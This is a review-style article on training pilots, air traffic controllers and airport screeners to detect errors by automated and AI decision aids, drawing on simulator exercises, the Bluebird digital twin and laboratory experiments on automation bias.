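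The inserted error imitates a human pilot's slip, not a failing AI aid, but the trainee still has to compare the reply with the instruction. The software also makes its own mistakes. Its best speech recognisers got 5.5% of words wrong on the clearest recordings and 15.9% on noisy ones. A trainee may therefore hear a wrong reply that nobody planned, and an instructor who logs only the planned errors could mark a correct challenge as a false alarm. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues recommend the system for simple exchanges early in training but still want human pseudo-pilots for complex ones.

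**In-seat instruction** is part of *evidence-based training*, recurrent airline training based on competencies and operational data instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. The instructor takes one pilot's seat and makes deliberate mistakes, such as letting the speed drop. The trainee in the other seat calls out the problem, gets no adequate response, then takes control and recovers the aircraft. EASA describes this as a way to reliably expose trainees to errors, since the pilot flying might not make a mistake in an ordinary scenario.

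An exercise in which the instructor deliberately flies badly seems a good model for AI aids that act, since the trainee practises taking over when in doubt. It is a weaker model for spotting a subtle false output, because trainees can see a falling airspeed on their own instruments and few will believe that the instructor's error is real.

**Threat projection** comes from airport security. Software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener either flags it or lets it through. The system then reveals that the threat was fictional and records the result. This happens during normal work, so screeners see many test images without knowing when to expect them. The method does not work with live air traffic because a controller cannot pause an aircraft the way a screener can hold a bag for a few seconds while the system reveals that the threat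 was fictional.

There is little evidence for these methods. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills with at least 150 medical students in three groups (no AI, AI alone, and AI with a drill), but they report no results. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues measured how well their software recognises speech, not whether trainees improved. EASA bases its case for in-seat instruction on the judgement of an international expert group and on data from loss-of-control events, in which the monitoring pilot often understood the situation better than the pilot flying. Threat projection produces daily data on how well screeners detect threats, since each projected image has a known answer. But showing that projection makes screeners better would require comparing them with similar screeners who work without it.

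### What Bluebird's digital twin could add

A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of a real system that uses data from it. Bluebird's digital twin copies the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 basic sectors, and holds records of more than 20 million flights. Pepper and colleagues built it to develop and test AI agents, but they also name controller training as a use.

The twin's main attraction for exposing trainees to AI failures is that much of the machinery already exists. The twin simulates aircraft inside a chosen sector and can replay real traffic outside it, so a trainee would receive aircraft as they really arrived. The simulated aircraft vary in speed and climb rate from run to run, as real ones do. A software pilot can delay or misunderstand an instruction. A controller can inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres, take over single aircraft and replay the whole run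 afterwards. Designers can also reproduce a scenario exactly and change one feature, so they can build two exercises that look alike but differ in whether the aid is right.

The twin also copies 31 practice exercises from the NATS basic course. Pepper and colleagues replayed real trainees' instructions in the twin and compared the aircraft's positions with those in the college's own simulator. The average errors for every exercise were well below the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically.

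The twin is promising but not ready. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) does not yet claim to have assured it, even for its main purpose of training and testing AI agents. The twin cannot yet handle holding patterns or conditional instructions. It represents the busier, lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, and designers must set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. Language models can generate new traffic scenarios from a written request, but someone still has to check that each scenario contains the requested conflicts. Neither paper reports results from human trainees who used the twin to practise catching AI errors.

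### A full exercise

In a hypothetical exercise, a controller receives advice that solves one conflict but creates another. Developers already look for this kind of error in their own systems. For example, the evaluation plan in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes preventing downstream conflicts and chains of interactions among several aircraft.

The exercise lasts 30 minutes, and the aid gives six pieces of advice. Five are correct. The fourth, at minute 14, is wrong.

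Aircraft A is flying east at 35,000 feet. Aircraft B is flying north at the same height, and the two will meet at minute 22. The aid advises the trainee to descend A to 33,000 feet, which would put it safely below B. But aircraft C is already at 33,000 feet, flying north on a route parallel to B's and 16 nautical miles further east, and A would meet it at minute 24. The aid leaves out C because it checks only aircraft on the sector's own radio frequency, and C is still on the neighbouring sector's frequency.

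The right answer is to send A to 34,000 feet, 1,000 feet below B and 1,000 feet above C. The designer keeps that level free of other traffic so that this solution works. The aid's advice looks more standard because eastbound aircraft at these heights normally use odd thousands of feet.

All three aircraft cover 8 nautical miles a minute. Because A and C approach at right angles, they are 11.3 miles (8 × √2) apart one minute before they meet. They come within 5 miles of each other at 23:33, about 27 seconds before they meet. If A has already descended, it needs about a minute to climb back to 34,000 feet, and the radio exchange and the pilot's reaction take another 30 seconds. The trainee must therefore give the instruction by about 22:00.

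| Time | Event | Cue | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The aid advises A to descend to 33,000 feet | C's flight strip shows entry at 33,000; radar shows C 80 miles south of A's route | Look for other traffic at 33,000, find C, reject the advice |
| 14:30 | A and B are still closing | The radar display | Descend A to 34,000, or choose another solution that clears both |
| 17:00 | C calls on the frequency | The pilot reports 33,000 feet | If A has descended, climb it to 34,000 |
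| 21:33 | A conventional conflict alert sounds | The alert names A and C | Climb A immediately |
| 22:00 | The climb to 34,000 is about to become too late | A is directly below B | After this, turn A or C as well |
| 23:33 | A and C come within 5 miles at the same height | | The trainee has not recovered |

The simulation keeps the conventional alert on because a real control room would have one. If a trainee reacts only to the alert, the instructor scores that separately, because the trainee needed another machine to notice the AI's error.

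The scoring sheet below includes results for an imaginary trainee who followed the advice, noticed the problem when C called, and then became too suspicious.

| Measure | What the instructor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Whether the trainee names the other traffic at 33,000 feet before answering the advice | No |
| Detection | The first clear sign of recognition: a rejection for the right reason, a question about C, or a correcting instruction | Yes, before the alert |
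| Time to detect | From 14:00 until that sign | 3 min 10 s |
| Recovery | Whether the trainee's own actions keep every aircraft apart | Yes, A at 34,000 by 19:10 |
| Quality of recovery | A grade from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" | Mostly achieved |
| Wrongful rejection | Correct advice that the trainee refuses as unsafe | 1 of 5 |

In the debrief, the instructor replays minute 14 with the aid's advice hidden and asks where A could go. If the trainee now finds C, they had the skill to spot it but didn't check the advice properly. The instructor then goes through the prepared list of cues. C's strip was on the board before the advice appeared, the radar showed C from the start, and C's pilot reported the height at 17:00. The instructor explains why the aid missed C only after covering these cues. The trainee can take away the habit of looking for incoming traffic at the new height before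 accepting any change of level.

The trainee then works a second version in which C enters at 31,000 feet. The aid gives the same advice, which is now correct. A trainee who has learned to check the advice will find C, see 2,000 feet of separation and accept, while one who has only learned to distrust the aid will refuse. The instructor also asks why the trainee rejected the correct advice earlier. Controllers often have good reasons to prefer their own solution, so the instructor should mark a refusal as wrongful on the sheet only if the trainee believed the advice was unsafe.

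### Scoring more than one exercise

Trainees who never notice the error have no detection time, so an average detection time leaves them out. The average can therefore improve after a course because the slowest trainees stopped detecting the error at all, even if no one got faster. A fairer report gives the share of trainees who detected the error by certain moments, such as before aircraft A began to descend and before the alert sounded.

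Grading a recovery is partly a matter of judgement, and instructors differ. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by AI agents. The instructors' rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is far better than chance, but one instructor's grade should not decide whether a course works. Times and separation distances from the simulator's log are a safer basis for that decision.

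A trainee who does well on a repeat of this exercise may have learned only to look for aircraft like C. A **transfer test** checks for this by using a failure that differs from those in training. The aid might overestimate a climb, or give no warning of a conflict. Extra practice alone could explain an improvement, so the test should also be given to trainees who spent the same hours in the simulator with an aid that never failed.

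**Retention** is how much of the improvement lasts. Testing it requires bringing trainees back later and giving them another new failure. The gap should be as long as the usual time between simulator sessions in that job. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator about every six months, so if the benefit fades after six weeks, they would go without it for most of the year.

### How many failures a test needs

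Suppose a trainee catches all ten inserted errors. The trainee's true miss rate could still be well above zero, because someone who misses a fifth of errors will sometimes have a run of ten successes. If the true miss rate is *p*, and each error is a separate trial, the chance of catching all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

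A trainee who catches all ten errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%. If the trainee misses one of the ten, that upper limit rises to about 39%.

| Errors inserted, all caught | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

As the first row shows, passing a reliance drill that uses only one or two mistakes proves very little, though failing it may reveal a problem. A pilot who met one failure in each of two simulator sessions a year would need about 30 years to reach the 59 failures at the other end of the table.

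Pooling results across trainees is the practical way to estimate how often they miss AI errors. If 59 trainees each meet one error and all of them catch it, the average miss rate for similar trainees is probably below 5%. That is enough evidence to judge a course, but not to certify any one trainee.

Comparing two courses takes even more trainees. With ten trainees per course, seven might catch an error after the old course and nine after the new one. If the courses were equally good, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still occur by chance more than half the time.

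The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Ten errors in one afternoon are not independent trials, because after the first one the trainee is looking for the next. A controller who catches all ten could still miss far more than 26% of errors in a quiet week when the aid has been right for months.

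## Laboratory experiments on meeting failures during training

The most direct way to test whether meeting failures during training helps is to train two groups alike, except that the aid fails for only one of them, and then compare how both handle a new failure. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a series of such experiments between 2006 and 2012. The participants were students, not pilots or controllers. The aid used no machine learning, and the researchers decided in advance when it would be wrong. The results are therefore evidence about how people learn from an aid's failures, whatever causes them.

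### The Berlin simulator

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system from the experiment on trust by Reichenbach and colleagues. Its subsystems normally keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits automatically while the student watches. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor fails, and the student must find the cause, order the right repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60 seconds the repair takes.

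Two small jobs compete for the student's attention, which is when complacency tends to appear. The student has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. An icon also appears once or twice a minute, and the student has to click on it as fast as possible.

The aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, and it names the cause. Either function can fail. A student who relies on the aid makes an omission error when it misses a fault, or a commission error when its diagnosis is wrong.

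The simulator's main strength is the way it measures checking. It hides the tank levels, gas flows and graphs until the student clicks on them, shows each for 10 seconds, and logs every click. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings a person needs in order to confirm each diagnosis. In the later version of the simulator, a simple fault needs two readings and a harder one three or four. The hardest need two readings and two trial adjustments to the system. The score for each diagnosis is:

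checking score = necessary steps taken ÷ necessary steps

If a diagnosis needs three readings and a student opens two of them, the score is 0.67, no matter how many irrelevant readings the student also opens. This gives the researchers a standard for how much checking was enough.

However, the score covers only the aid's diagnoses. While the aid is silent, nobody can list the readings a careful person should open, so the researchers count clicks per minute instead. They can use that count to compare how often two groups looked, but not to determine whether either group looked often enough.

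### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

The group's first training experiment had 24 participants. During training, the aid gave some of them a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But Bahner and colleagues report that these participants looked at the system no more often than the others while the aid was silent.

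Better checking may not have reduced errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that experiment, five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. Five errors across two groups are too few to show whether the training prevented any.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for ignoring the prescribed procedure. On the first day, students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail. The aid caught all ten training faults for 12 students but missed two for the other 11. The researchers asked students to write down every fault they noticed and told them after each 20-minute unit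 how well they had done. The training therefore combined failures with feedback, and students might have learned much less from a failure they didn't notice.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures did not react before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. These percentages match eight of 10 students and two of 11, so two students' results seem to be missing. The gap is 62 percentage points, but with so few students the true gap could be between about 20 and 80.

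By the second miss, three faults later, the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The students without failure training had by then experienced one miss, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from two misses in training. A controller could learn the same lesson from the first real conflict that a warning tool misses, but failure exposure in a simulator lets controllers learn it before real aircraft are involved.

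Training with misses also made students check the system more often while the aid was silent. They opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 in the other group. That is a third more, or about 0.9 standard deviations, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

Their handling of diagnoses did not change. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnoses. When the aid finally named the wrong cause, 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed it, split almost evenly between the two groups.

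Those equal shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the fourteenth fault the comparison group had also experienced two misses. The checking scores from the first nine faults are a fairer comparison, since only one group had seen the aid fail by then. Those scores did not differ between the groups either. Every student had experienced at least two misses before the wrong diagnosis appeared, and most still followed it.

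Put together, the two experiments give this pattern:

| Failure met in training | Later checking of diagnoses | Later watching while the aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | More thorough | No clear change |
| Missed faults | No clear change | About a third more readings opened |

Students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools and judged each on its own record. The entry "no clear change" is cautious because groups of about a dozen would reliably reveal only a difference of more than one standard deviation. The finding about silent periods after wrong diagnoses came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues designed an experiment to test the idea from the opposite direction.

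A later experiment with 45 participants, with a week between training and testing, supports the pattern. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or one that sometimes missed them. In the three-hour test, the aid failed in both ways. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. Wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did, which agrees with what Wickens and colleagues found at the first failure of an aid.

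*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) concerns how an imperfect decision aid's lean towards one kind of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it during a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. This task is much closer to a controller's work than running a life-support system is, but the study does not cover whether earlier training changes how people react to the aid's errors.

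### Is specific learning a fault?

Bahner and colleagues take a favourable view of the results in the table, which could also be read as a failure to generalise. If an alarm has missed two faults and the diagnoses have always been right, it makes sense to watch the alarm more closely but not the diagnoses. People who lost trust in every function of an aid because one had failed would waste effort and reject good advice. On this view, the students learned what the training showed them, and training should include a failure of each function.

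Keeping separate track records for an aid's functions may mislead a pilot when one trained model is behind them all. A model that draws a runway outline around a taxiway may draw no outline at all in slightly different light. A pilot who has seen it draw nothing in low sun therefore has good reason to doubt the outlines it does draw in low sun. The Berlin students did not become more careful with one function after the other failed, even though both belonged to the same device. An instructor could explain the link in the debrief, but neither experiment tested whether an explanation would make trainees more careful with the other function.

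Showing trainees every failure is also impractical for more complex tools. The Berlin aid had two main functions, so two kinds of failure covered most of what could go wrong. A tool that predicts climbs, ranks solutions and warns of conflicts can fail in many more ways, because each function can fail in several. Instructors will have to choose which failures to show, and the specificity results suggest that trainees will be least prepared for the ones left out.

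### What a single earlier failure does

Manzey and colleagues tested how people respond to a wrong diagnosis from an aid when they have not met such failures in training. They trained 56 engineering students on the same task, gave an aid to 42 of them, and had the other 14 work by hand. They told the 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the experiment, the aid was right 18 times and then wrong once. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 who worked by hand misdiagnosed the same fault.

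The comparison with manual work rules out the explanation that the fault was too hard. Most of the students who followed the aid could probably have found the right answer alone. The aid was still valuable. In the opening block, when everyone worked by hand, the groups chose the right repair first time for 81% to 87% of faults. With the aid, that rose to almost 100%, excluding the one planned error.

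Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check, while the other 11 had opened all the readings they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. For an instructor, pausing over a contradictory reading is therefore a better sign that a trainee has noticed the contradiction than just opening the reading.

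The aid came in three versions. The first named the fault, the second also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the third carried out those steps once the student approved. Of the 14 students using each version, six, seven and five respectively followed the wrong diagnosis, but these numbers are too small to rank the versions. Students using the third version took about 21 seconds to approve a diagnosis and order the repair, compared with 28 for the others, and they more often skipped the trial adjustments that the hardest faults required.

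Students whose aid had acted for them also lost some practice in recovery. When the researchers withdrew the aid for the last block, these students were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within limits by hand than at the start, while students whose aid had only diagnosed or advised had improved. Teaching the first group to catch more errors would still leave them less ready to deal with the consequences.

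The largest test of exposure is the experiment with 88 students that Reichenbach and colleagues first reported in 2010. Manzey and colleagues published it again in fuller form in 2012, so it counts as one piece of evidence, not two. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and half did not. All of them met one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses. These are the numbers who followed it:

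| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure reduced commission errors by more than three-quarters, a drop of 16 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 30). If one more student with failure experience had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

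A further doubt is that nearly all of the benefit in the table comes from the students who worked for half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours, three students without failure experience made the error, compared with two who had it. The protection may have faded during those two hours, or the real benefit may have been the same in both groups and the small counts differed by chance. Manzey and colleagues favour a lasting effect, because students who had met a failure kept opening more of the necessary readings in every block. That is reasonable evidence that the habit of checking lasted for two hours, but the error counts don't confirm that it still prevented mistakes.

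The experiment was also not quite a test of training, because students met the early failure at the start of their working session rather than in a separate course, and the critical failure followed on the same day. It shows the value of an early bad experience with an aid, and a simulator course would try to reproduce that experience.

### One critical event per person

Each of the 88 students met one critical wrong diagnosis, at the end, so there is only one yes-or-no result per person. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people are more prone to automation bias than others, since only a minority followed the wrong advice. They may be right, but one result per person is not enough to establish this. If one student in five makes the error, a fifth of students might make it every time, or every student might make it on a fifth of such occasions.

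An employer would want to know which is right. If a few people are especially prone to slips, it makes sense to find and coach them. If everyone slips occasionally, coaching those who happened to fail a test would achieve little, and the employer should change the course or the job instead.

To test the first-failure effect, researchers need more people, or the same people with a series of unfamiliar aids. Adding more wrong diagnoses for each student cannot settle the question, because a person meets an aid's first failure only once. Later tests measure how someone behaves after a failure, and each failure also trains them. In the misses experiment, a single event cut the comparison group's error rate from 80% to 22%.

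### The cost in trust, and how long the benefit lasts

Trainees who see an aid fail may stop trusting it, even if it is nearly always right. In the 88-student experiment, trust recovered slowly after an early wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues found that a second wrong diagnosis lowered trust again, but by less than the first. In the experiment with 45 people, training led to differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test a week later.

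Students who met an early failure opened more of the necessary readings than the others did, yet took no longer, on average, to decide on a diagnosis. Their lower trust could still have led them to reject correct diagnoses, but the 88-student experiment did not measure how often this happened. So the fall in commission errors alone cannot show whether the students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice or only more suspicious of all advice.

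There is some reason to think they became better at it. In AutoCAMS, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who suspected an error could confirm it with a few clicks. The result may not apply to aids whose outputs nobody can check independently.

The longest gap between training and test in these experiments is one week. In the others, participants met the critical failure within hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience build up over months and years in real work but have to be compressed into an afternoon in the laboratory. An airline pilot may see hundreds of correct outputs in the six months between simulator sessions, whereas the students saw at most 20. An effect that lasts through 20 correct diagnoses might not last through 500, and none of these experiments tested that.

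The choice of participants also limits how far the results apply to pilots and controllers. Most were engineering students in their twenties who were paid 40 to 70 euros and had known the system for a few days. Manzey and colleagues argue that such students resemble the people who operate systems of this kind, and the students had trained long enough to diagnose faults well by hand. But they lost nothing if they ordered the wrong repair. Professionals are responsible for real aircraft, which might make them more careful from the start and leave less for exposure to failures to improve. They also have years of experience with tools that worked, so one staged failure may affect them less than it did someone who had first used the aid that day.

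### More practice without failures

An easier remedy would be to give people more time with the aid before they use it for real. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested this as one factor in an experiment with 120 non-pilots. After ten minutes of manual practice, each participant trained with automation in a flight simulation for either 30 or 60 minutes. Participants had to detect automation malfunctions while tracking a target and managing fuel. The automation's reliability was low, moderate or high.

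Singh and colleagues report that high, constant reliability increased complacency, which they define as failing to detect a malfunction. They mention no benefit from the longer training among their main results. The longer training may still have helped, but the lack of a reported benefit fits the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not remove complacency.

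A plausible reason is that people who spend an extra half-hour with a reliable aid mostly see it get things right, which makes them more fluent with the aid but gives them no reason to check it. Practice with a less reliable aid includes more failures, so the reliability result is what one would expect if people learn from failures. But one would expect the same result if people simply adjust to the aid in front of them, so it does not show that any lesson carried over from training.

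### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their June 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Several researchers had already found complacency and bias hard to reduce. Bahner and colleagues, for instance, cite Bailey and Scerbo's work on monitoring highly reliable systems and a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and others. Manzey's own laboratory had also published its experiments on wrong diagnoses and on misses, which showed better checking but no clear fall in commission errors. The 88-student experiment, the best evidence of such a fall, came out after the review.

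The conclusion that instructions alone are not enough has held up fairly well. In all of these Berlin experiments, researchers warned the students that the aid could fail. Among students who had not seen it give a wrong diagnosis before, 20% to 74% still followed one, depending on the experiment. The experiments cannot show whether the warning helped, because every group received one. Even more students might have followed the aid without it.

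The verdict on training is correct if "prevent" means reducing errors to zero. Two of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis still followed another, and two of the 11 who had trained with misses still overlooked the next one. But the experiments contradict the verdict if it means that training makes no useful difference. Omission errors count as automation bias under the usual definition, and a paper published two years before the review had found that experience of misses reduced them from 80% to 18%. The 88-student experiment then showed a similar but more fragile benefit for commission errors.

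Manzey himself does not seem to consider the matter settled. In 2012, he and his colleagues recommended that training designers consider having trainees experience failures, citing the review in support. The most defensible verdict is narrower than the review's wording. Warnings and ordinary practice do not prevent automation bias, but experiencing a particular kind of failure makes errors of that kind less common for at least a few hours.

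How much exposure to failures could help depends on which step of the correction it improves. If it only makes people check more, it won't help those who look at the right reading without taking it in. In the 56-student experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid made the error, and 11 of those 18 had already checked everything. Perfect checking by all 42 could therefore have prevented at most seven errors, leaving an error rate of at least 26%.

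The 88-student experiment gives a little hope that exposure does more than this. Students who had met a failure opened only slightly more of the necessary readings, but errors fell by more than three-quarters. Perhaps an early failure also makes people pay more attention to the readings they open. Alternatively, the few students who skipped readings may have been the ones most at risk, so a small rise in the average was enough to protect them. Eleven errors are too few to decide between these explanations. An experiment could test them by asking every trainee, before and after exposure, what the readings showed.

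## Flight-simulator experiments with pilots

Unlike the Berlin students, airline pilots have cross-checked instruments for years and work beside a colleague whose job includes catching their mistakes. Researchers have tried two kinds of relevant training, a briefing about automation bias and practice with failures that pilots cannot predict. Other simulator experiments measured how pilots cope with false or startling indications without first training them to do so. All these experiments used conventional instruments or scripted aids, not machine learning.

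### A briefing about automation bias

A briefing takes a few minutes and no simulator time, so it would be the obvious choice if it worked. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested one on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a desktop computer while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. A scripted aid announced these events and named the button to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka told all the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so a glance at them was enough to catch any error.

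The students received one of three sets of instructions:

| What the students heard | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| They *can* check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| They *must* check every directive | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| They must check every directive, because people rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

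The briefing in the last row cut commission errors by about a third, or 0.75 standard deviations, compared with the ordinary instructions. The true reduction is likely between 0.4 and 2.1 errors out of six. The briefed students still followed more than four in ten wrong directives. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which made no difference.

Skitka's results only partly support her conclusion that explaining automation bias helped and ordering people to verify did not. The full briefing fairly clearly worked better than telling people they may check, but it is much less clear that the explanation adds anything to a firm order. The briefed students made 0.72 fewer errors than those who were only told they had to verify, but with about 32 individuals or pairs per group, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more.

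The briefing had no effect on omission errors. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), report the same split between the two kinds of error. This is plausibly because people can follow the rule "check before you press" only when a directive appears. To catch a missed event, students have to keep scanning the gauges while the joystick task demands attention, and a briefing does not free up any attention. Practice may help more, since the Berlin students who had experienced missed faults opened about a third more readings while their aid was silent.

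An earlier experiment in the same report suggests why a general warning achieves so little. Skitka gave 80 students the same kind of task, half of them with the aid. Those with it missed an average of 2.44 of six critical events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for those without it. The students with the aid guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong ones. They already believed that the aid was often wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning. Students who felt more strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

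### Do professional crews behave the same way?

In the experiment with 144 students, pairs followed as many wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as students working alone. The "co-pilots" in these pairs also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work, so both partners had a reason to rely on the aid for monitoring.

Skitka's collaborators ran a parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center with professional pilots in two-person crews. Automation bias persisted across the samples when two people shared the job, but the evidence for this from pilots is weaker because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

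The researchers reported that the briefing reduced errors among students, but they did not report a benefit for the professional crews. The best predictors of how well a crew handled the aid's errors were the crew's performance on an ordinary flight leg and the importance of the event. Pilots may already know what the briefing says, or a few minutes of talk may be too little to change habits formed over thousands of hours. The researchers could also have missed a modest benefit, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.75 standard deviations takes about 30 crews in each group, which is a large sample of professional pilots.

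Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly scenarios in which the automation missed events or gave wrong indications. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. Instructors cannot assume that making pilots accountable will make them feel accountable.

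Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots falsely remembered seeing cues. Pilots who expected certain signs to accompany a real problem later described seeing them. The two-person crews had the same kind of false memories after a false engine-fire warning. A trainee who claims in the debrief to have checked a second instrument may therefore be sincerely mistaken, so instructors should compare the account with the simulator's recording.

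### Practice with failures that pilots cannot predict

Airlines can run much of their simulator training as a fixed list, so pilots know which failure is coming and roughly when. Annemarie Landman, who studies pilot training at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, first showed that airline pilots have trouble when a stall comes as a surprise. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to change it quickly. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle". She also said that she had found a danger in this experiment but not a way to train for it.

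Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared two ways of practising. Pilots flew a simulated aircraft that most of them did not know and dealt with problems that made it hard to control. Ten practised with varied, unpredictable failures, and the others had predictable practice. A Delft thesis, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, describes a design so similar that it is probably the same experiment. The thesis reports that 21 airline pilots took part and that the training involved half an hour of flight time.

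All the pilots then faced a surprise situation. Those whose practice had been unpredictable used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost. Airspeed matters because the rudder and other control surfaces get their force from the air flowing over them, so a pilot who slows down too much with a damaged rudder or a dead engine may lose control. Landman and colleagues conclude that unpredictable and varied practice helps pilots apply their training in unexpected situations.

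This experiment is the best evidence from pilots that the way people practise failures changes how they handle new ones, but its sample was small. With about ten pilots per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Differences found in such small experiments tend to be overestimates, so an airline should expect a smaller benefit. The experiment also combined variety with unpredictability, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if an instructor could offer only one of them, for instance by moving the same failure to a different minute.

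The training also helps pilots more with recovering from a problem than with recognizing one. A pilot whose aircraft rolls and yaws already knows something is wrong, and the hard part is working out what has changed and flying accordingly. If an AI aid draws its runway outline around a taxiway, the aircraft still handles normally, so pilots may never reach the stage where this practice would help. Landman's result supports varying the type and timing of an AI aid's errors, as the evidence from Berlin also suggests, but it provides little evidence about whether pilots would start to check a crisp and plausible display.

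### False indications in the cockpit

The experiment closest to testing pilots with wrong AI outputs used false indications from conventional safety systems. For *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly short trips on a desktop simulator. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three more, each with a different kind of false indication. The pilots knew that the research was about interference with aircraft systems, but not which systems would be affected or when.

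| False indication | Evidence against it | Pilots' first response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm for rising ground, at about 500 feet on the approach | Good weather, flat terrain and a known position | 20 climbed away; 10 landed | 12 pilots switched the system off |
| Repeated instructions to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist | The warnings came far too often, and controllers saw no such aircraft | 29 followed the instructions while the system gave them | 15 turned off the instructions but kept traffic alerts; 11 switched the system off |
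| A descent path leading to the far end of the runway, with no alarm | Heights on the approach chart, and lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high | 26 broke off the approach; 4 corrected their path and landed | 25 would not trust the path again during the flight |

The false descent path is the best match for a silent error by a runway-detection aid. It looked and moved normally but lay 352 feet above the true path. All 30 pilots realised that something was wrong, including the four who landed. Those who climbed away began to do so at about 930 feet on average, with a little over a minute left before touchdown. Many said that everything had seemed fine until the lights beside the runway came into view. The pilots recognised the error reliably only once they had a second source they could read at a glance. Several said they would have noticed much later in poor visibility.

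Thirty detections out of thirty are still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The miss rate in ordinary flying could be even higher, because pilots who volunteer for research on interference are looking for it.

Recovery from the false path was straightforward because pilots already had alternatives. Of the 26 who broke off the approach, nine came back using satellite-based navigation, eight kept the sideways guidance and ignored the vertical guidance, six landed by eye, and three used other ground-based aids. Not all of them had worked out exactly what had failed, but they knew enough to stop using the suspect source.

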